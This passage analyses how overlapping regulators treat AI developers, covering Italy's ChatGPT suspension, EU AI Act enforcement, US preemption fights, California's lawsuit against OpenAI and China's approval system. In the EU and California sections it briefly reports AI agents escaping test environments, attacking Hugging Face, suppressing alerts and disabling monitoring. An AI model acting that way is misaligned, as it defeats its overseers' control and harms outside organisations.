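Overlap also occurs within a single government. Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), showed that Congress often gives several agencies parts of the same problem. They argued against routinely merging the agencies, because each has its own expertise and may notice what another misses. They preferred coordination through consultation, written agreements, joint rules and White House supervision. In car regulation, one of their examples, one federal agency regulates greenhouse gases, another regulates fuel economy, and California sets its own standards. In 2010 the federal agencies issued joint standards that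 California agreed to accept, so carmakers could design one national fleet. AI developers have no equivalent arrangement, and when OpenAI planned the launch of GPT-5.6 with two White House offices, the Commerce Secretary still told it to wait for other agencies.

### Three approvals with invented odds

Suppose that three governments must each approve a model for their own market, that they decide independently, and that each consents with probability 0.8.

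| Governments that consent | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.512 |
| Exactly two | 0.384 |
| Exactly one | 0.096 |
| None | 0.008 |

The developer can launch everywhere with probability 0.51 and in at least one market with probability 0.99. If the markets are worth 60, 30 and 10, a developer that launches only if it can do so everywhere expects to gain about 51. If it launches wherever it can, it expects to gain 80. Launching market by market is therefore better unless the separate launches cost more than about 29.

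Delay gives developers a similar reason to launch separately in each market. Suppose every government eventually consents, taking one month with probability 0.8 and four months with probability 0.2. A worldwide launch has to wait for the slowest government, which takes about 2.5 months on average. With separate launches, the average wait in each market is 1.6 months.

The advantage shrinks if the governments tend to agree. If they all rely on the same test and always reach the same decision, the model launches everywhere with probability 0.8 and nowhere with probability 0.2. Joint testing would make a worldwide launch more likely, but a developer refused by one government could no longer hope that another would approve the model.

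Publishing the weights changes the calculation more. A developer that needs permission from only one of the three governments to publish has a 0.99 chance of getting it. People in the other two countries can then download the model, so the most permissive government in effect decides for all three.

Some rules are easier than others for a developer to follow in only one market. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the law professor Anu Bradford argued that companies follow EU rules worldwide when a separate European product would be difficult or expensive to make. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can easily change a launch date, an age check or a filter for one country. Training a separate model for each country would be expensive, so a rule about testing during training or protecting the model's weights is much more likely to affect users everywhere.

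### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy provided an early test in 2023. At the end of March its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data for training and did not check users' ages. It also cited a data breach earlier that month. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

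In April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after explaining its use of data more clearly, giving Europeans a way to object to the use of their data for training, and asking Italian users to confirm their age. The dispute with Italy therefore led to changes elsewhere in Europe too. On 25 April OpenAI had also let users worldwide turn off their chat history, which kept those chats out of training. The timing suggests that Italy's demands may have influenced this change, but OpenAI could already have been planning it.

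Some Italians got around the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Use of tools that hide a person's location rose at the same time, which probably explains part of the recovery.

The settlement restored the service but didn't end the investigation. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal. By then the company had made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, so Ireland's regulator would take the lead on later privacy questions. This meant OpenAI could deal directly with fewer authorities, though it was still subject to European privacy law.

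The Chinese company DeepSeek responded differently in January 2025, telling the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights of its models.

### The European Commission's powers and first requests

The Garante was one of many national privacy regulators, whereas the EU's AI Act gives the Commission direct responsibility for general-purpose models. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission's AI Office can first demand documents, then evaluate the model itself, with access to its source code if necessary. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or, at the extreme, withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual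 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act also allows settlements, in which a developer can offer commitments during talks and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. This resembles Segerson and Miceli's bargain under a regulatory threat, except that the regulator already has the power it threatens to use. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal compliance talks as the Commission's first choice, even after it gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

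Developers had already responded differently to the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that sign can expect more trust and fewer requests for information than those that don't.

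Some companies stayed out of the informal talks without openly refusing. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, more than 30 had neither joined nor published detailed summaries of their training data. The AI Office sent them formal requests in late August. It sent separate requests about security, outside testing and monitoring after launch to companies including some of the most advanced developers. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests had gone to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

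The Commission then turned to the summer's breaches, sending OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents, but her staff still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe.

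The AI Act may not cover those breaches, because they happened during testing and some lawyers think the Act applies only once a model is on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Nobody has tested that reading in court. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can withdraw a finished model but has little control over the experiments that alarmed it.

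Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said that by early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, although the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not used them to restrict a model. The Garante used an emergency privacy order and got OpenAI to agree to terms within a month. But the Garante was dealing with a service already processing Italians' data, whereas the Commission had to establish what had happened inside two American companies.

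The AI Office may also be too small for the job. Christoph cites a recommendation that the staff supervising general-purpose models grow to at least 160 by 2030. Concentrating authority in one office avoids disagreements among 27 national regulators, but if that office is understaffed, enforcement is delayed for the whole EU.

### State laws and the federal attempt to replace them

The United States has been debating whether to concentrate authority in the same way. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI safety, so a developer may have to follow several versions of the same duty. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. New York's law will require reports within 72 hours once it takes effect in January 2027. A company with one incident team might work to the shortest deadline.

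Developers can't easily avoid these laws by withholding a model from one state. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California could regulate their conduct there even if they had no customers in the state.

Federal attempts to override state AI laws have so far failed or stalled. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then issued an executive order that told agencies to challenge state laws and consider withholding federal money, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order "can't block states". *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026.

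That month Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill. It would have stopped states from regulating how companies build models for three years, while letting them regulate how people use them. Large developers would have faced an independent audit every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

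A single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the two sponsors split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that parts of the package passed the Science Committee in July but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went to a different committee. Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

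The November election changed the bargaining over the FRONTIER Act. Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The June draft would have replaced several authorities with one, at least on how developers build models. Trahan's version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so a developer that wanted one national practice would still have to watch for stricter state laws.

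Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. A federal law therefore needs Republican support. Democrats must also agree among themselves. Lau, Frame and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. This is an ordinary form of the overlap that Freeman and Rossi described.

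### California's suit against OpenAI

While Congress negotiated, California used existing laws. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. He alleged that the company had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and had misled the public about its safety practices. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also cited OpenAI's disclosure that some agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

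IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two legal claims. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state alleges misleading statements and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Its public nuisance claim is that unsafe testing threatens many people and that the possible harm outweighs the testing's social value. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state hasn't shown that each of these incidents was a cyberattack.

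California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from unlawful conduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far higher if each misleading statement counted separately, but the order to change its practices is probably the more serious threat. Although California has no power to approve releases, such an order could delay a model by requiring better safeguards before training or testing continued.

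OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singled out the company for a problem every major AI lab had found. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. The office says the company has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court had ruled on either claim.

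The Unfair Competition Law covers businesses in general, so the June draft in Congress would probably not have blocked that claim. A federal law could therefore replace every state law written for frontier AI without stopping suits like this one. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm its chatbot allegedly caused users. Florida says it sued first, on 1 June, and its suit also names Sam Altman (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

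California also has a lot to lose if its AI companies leave or shrink. The Los Angeles Times reports that the industry attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026 and helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. About half of the money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. This economic risk did not stop the suit, but it may make the state more willing to settle.

### China's approval before launch

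In China the state is a veto player for public AI services, but its August 2023 rules exempt research and services not offered to the public in mainland China. Companies made use of this distinction between public and non-public services. Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but largely limited it to invited users for more than five months. It opened the service to everyone on 31 August, two weeks after the rules took effect, when the authorities cleared a first group of companies.

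Companies have known fairly precisely what to test since a national standards committee published requirements in February 2024. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a sample of questions it should answer. Developers can train and filter a model to meet those figures before applying. The tests deal largely with political and other prohibited content, so passing them is weak evidence that a model can't help a hacker.

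By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year. Another 105 applications had used a simpler local registration for products built on an already accepted model. The simpler registration gives small companies a reason to build on an accepted model instead of training their own. The administration doesn't publish a list of refusals, so we can't tell from these figures how often it blocks a model or how many companies never apply.

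OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China. Apple works with a local partner instead, and Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025 that iPhones sold there would use Alibaba's technology. China's filing requirements are only one reason for these choices, since American companies also have to consider US policy and their own security.

### How the US restrictions of June reached other countries

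A government can also stop people abroad from using a model that their own governments allow. Commerce's June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had this effect. When Commerce partly relaxed the order on 26 June, the only customers to benefit were approved US organisations. A foreign bank or power company that wanted to use one of these models to find flaws in its own systems had to wait at least until the controls ended on 30 June.

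The order also affected foreign governments' ability to test the models. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but its foreign staff would have needed a US licence to use the model while the order was in force. The European Commission already had less access. It had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without agreeing on access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI, on its own initiative, had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber.

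Since August the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. If the US Commerce Department imposed similar controls again, a developer might face either an EU fine for refusing access or a US penalty for granting it. The EU and the US could avoid this by agreeing on a licence for official testers. Without one, the US government has a say in whether European officials can examine a model used in Europe.

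Nobody has published a count of the foreign users who lost access in June or of the harm they suffered. The interruption lasted only 18 days, and many users could switch to another model. The greater effect may be on later decisions, because a hospital in Madrid or a ministry in Ottawa now knows that an American order can remove, without notice, a model it depends on.

### Delay, stricter practice and avoidance

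In past launches, Europeans often waited longer for AI services. The dates below are for consumer services, and all precede the Commission's enforcement powers.

| Service | First public access | EU launch | Gap | British launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 16 weeks | With the United States |
| Anthropic's Claude.ai | 11 July 2023 | 14 May 2024 | 44 weeks | With the United States |
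| OpenAI's video generator Sora | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 12 weeks | With the EU |

Britain had kept privacy rules very similar to the EU's, yet Bard and Claude.ai launched there months before they launched in the EU, so the wording of the law can't explain the whole gap. In Bard's case, Ireland's regulator said in June 2023 that Google had not given it enough information about privacy, so the delay was probably regulatory. Languages, computing capacity and commercial priorities could explain some of the other gaps.

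There is less evidence of developers adopting stricter practices everywhere. OpenAI's chat-history setting is a possible example, and a shared deadline for incident reports could become another. Bonta's suit may produce a clearer example. If a court orders OpenAI to isolate its test systems properly, the company is unlikely to do so only in California.

Avoidance is easiest to see in Meta's licences. In 2024, after calling Europe's regulatory environment unpredictable, Meta withheld the rights to use its Llama 3.2 image-reading models from individuals and companies based in the EU. Europeans could still use products other companies built with them. Because the weights were public, the licence could also do little to stop anyone willing to ignore it.

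When several governments share authority, developers that could separate one market from the others have delayed or avoided releasing models there. Shared authority seems more likely to make developers' training, testing and security practices stricter everywhere, but no strong case had confirmed this by early December.

### Launch dates that would settle the question

A better test would record when each leading developer released each model in the United States, Britain, Switzerland and the EU from 2024 onward. Britain and Switzerland are useful comparisons because their privacy rules are broadly similar to the EU's but they aren't subject to the AI Act. If the gap in release dates between these two countries and the EU grew after August 2026 for the same developers and kinds of product, the Commission's powers would be a likely cause. If all four markets started getting models later, the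 explanation could be a stricter common practice, the summer's safety incidents or a shortage of computing power.

The comparison has to include models never released in the EU and features left out of European versions, because otherwise companies that avoided the EU would appear to have released promptly there. It should also separate companies that signed the code of practice from those that refused. If delays grew for Meta, which refused, but not for the signatories, the Commission's promise to trust signatories more would have had some practical value, unless Meta was slower everywhere.

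Researchers would need a different measure for China. They would compare the date a company applied with the date it opened the service, but outsiders usually know only when the authorities accepted it. Company records of applications, withdrawals and refusals would show whether the process delays most models or mainly discourages developers from applying.
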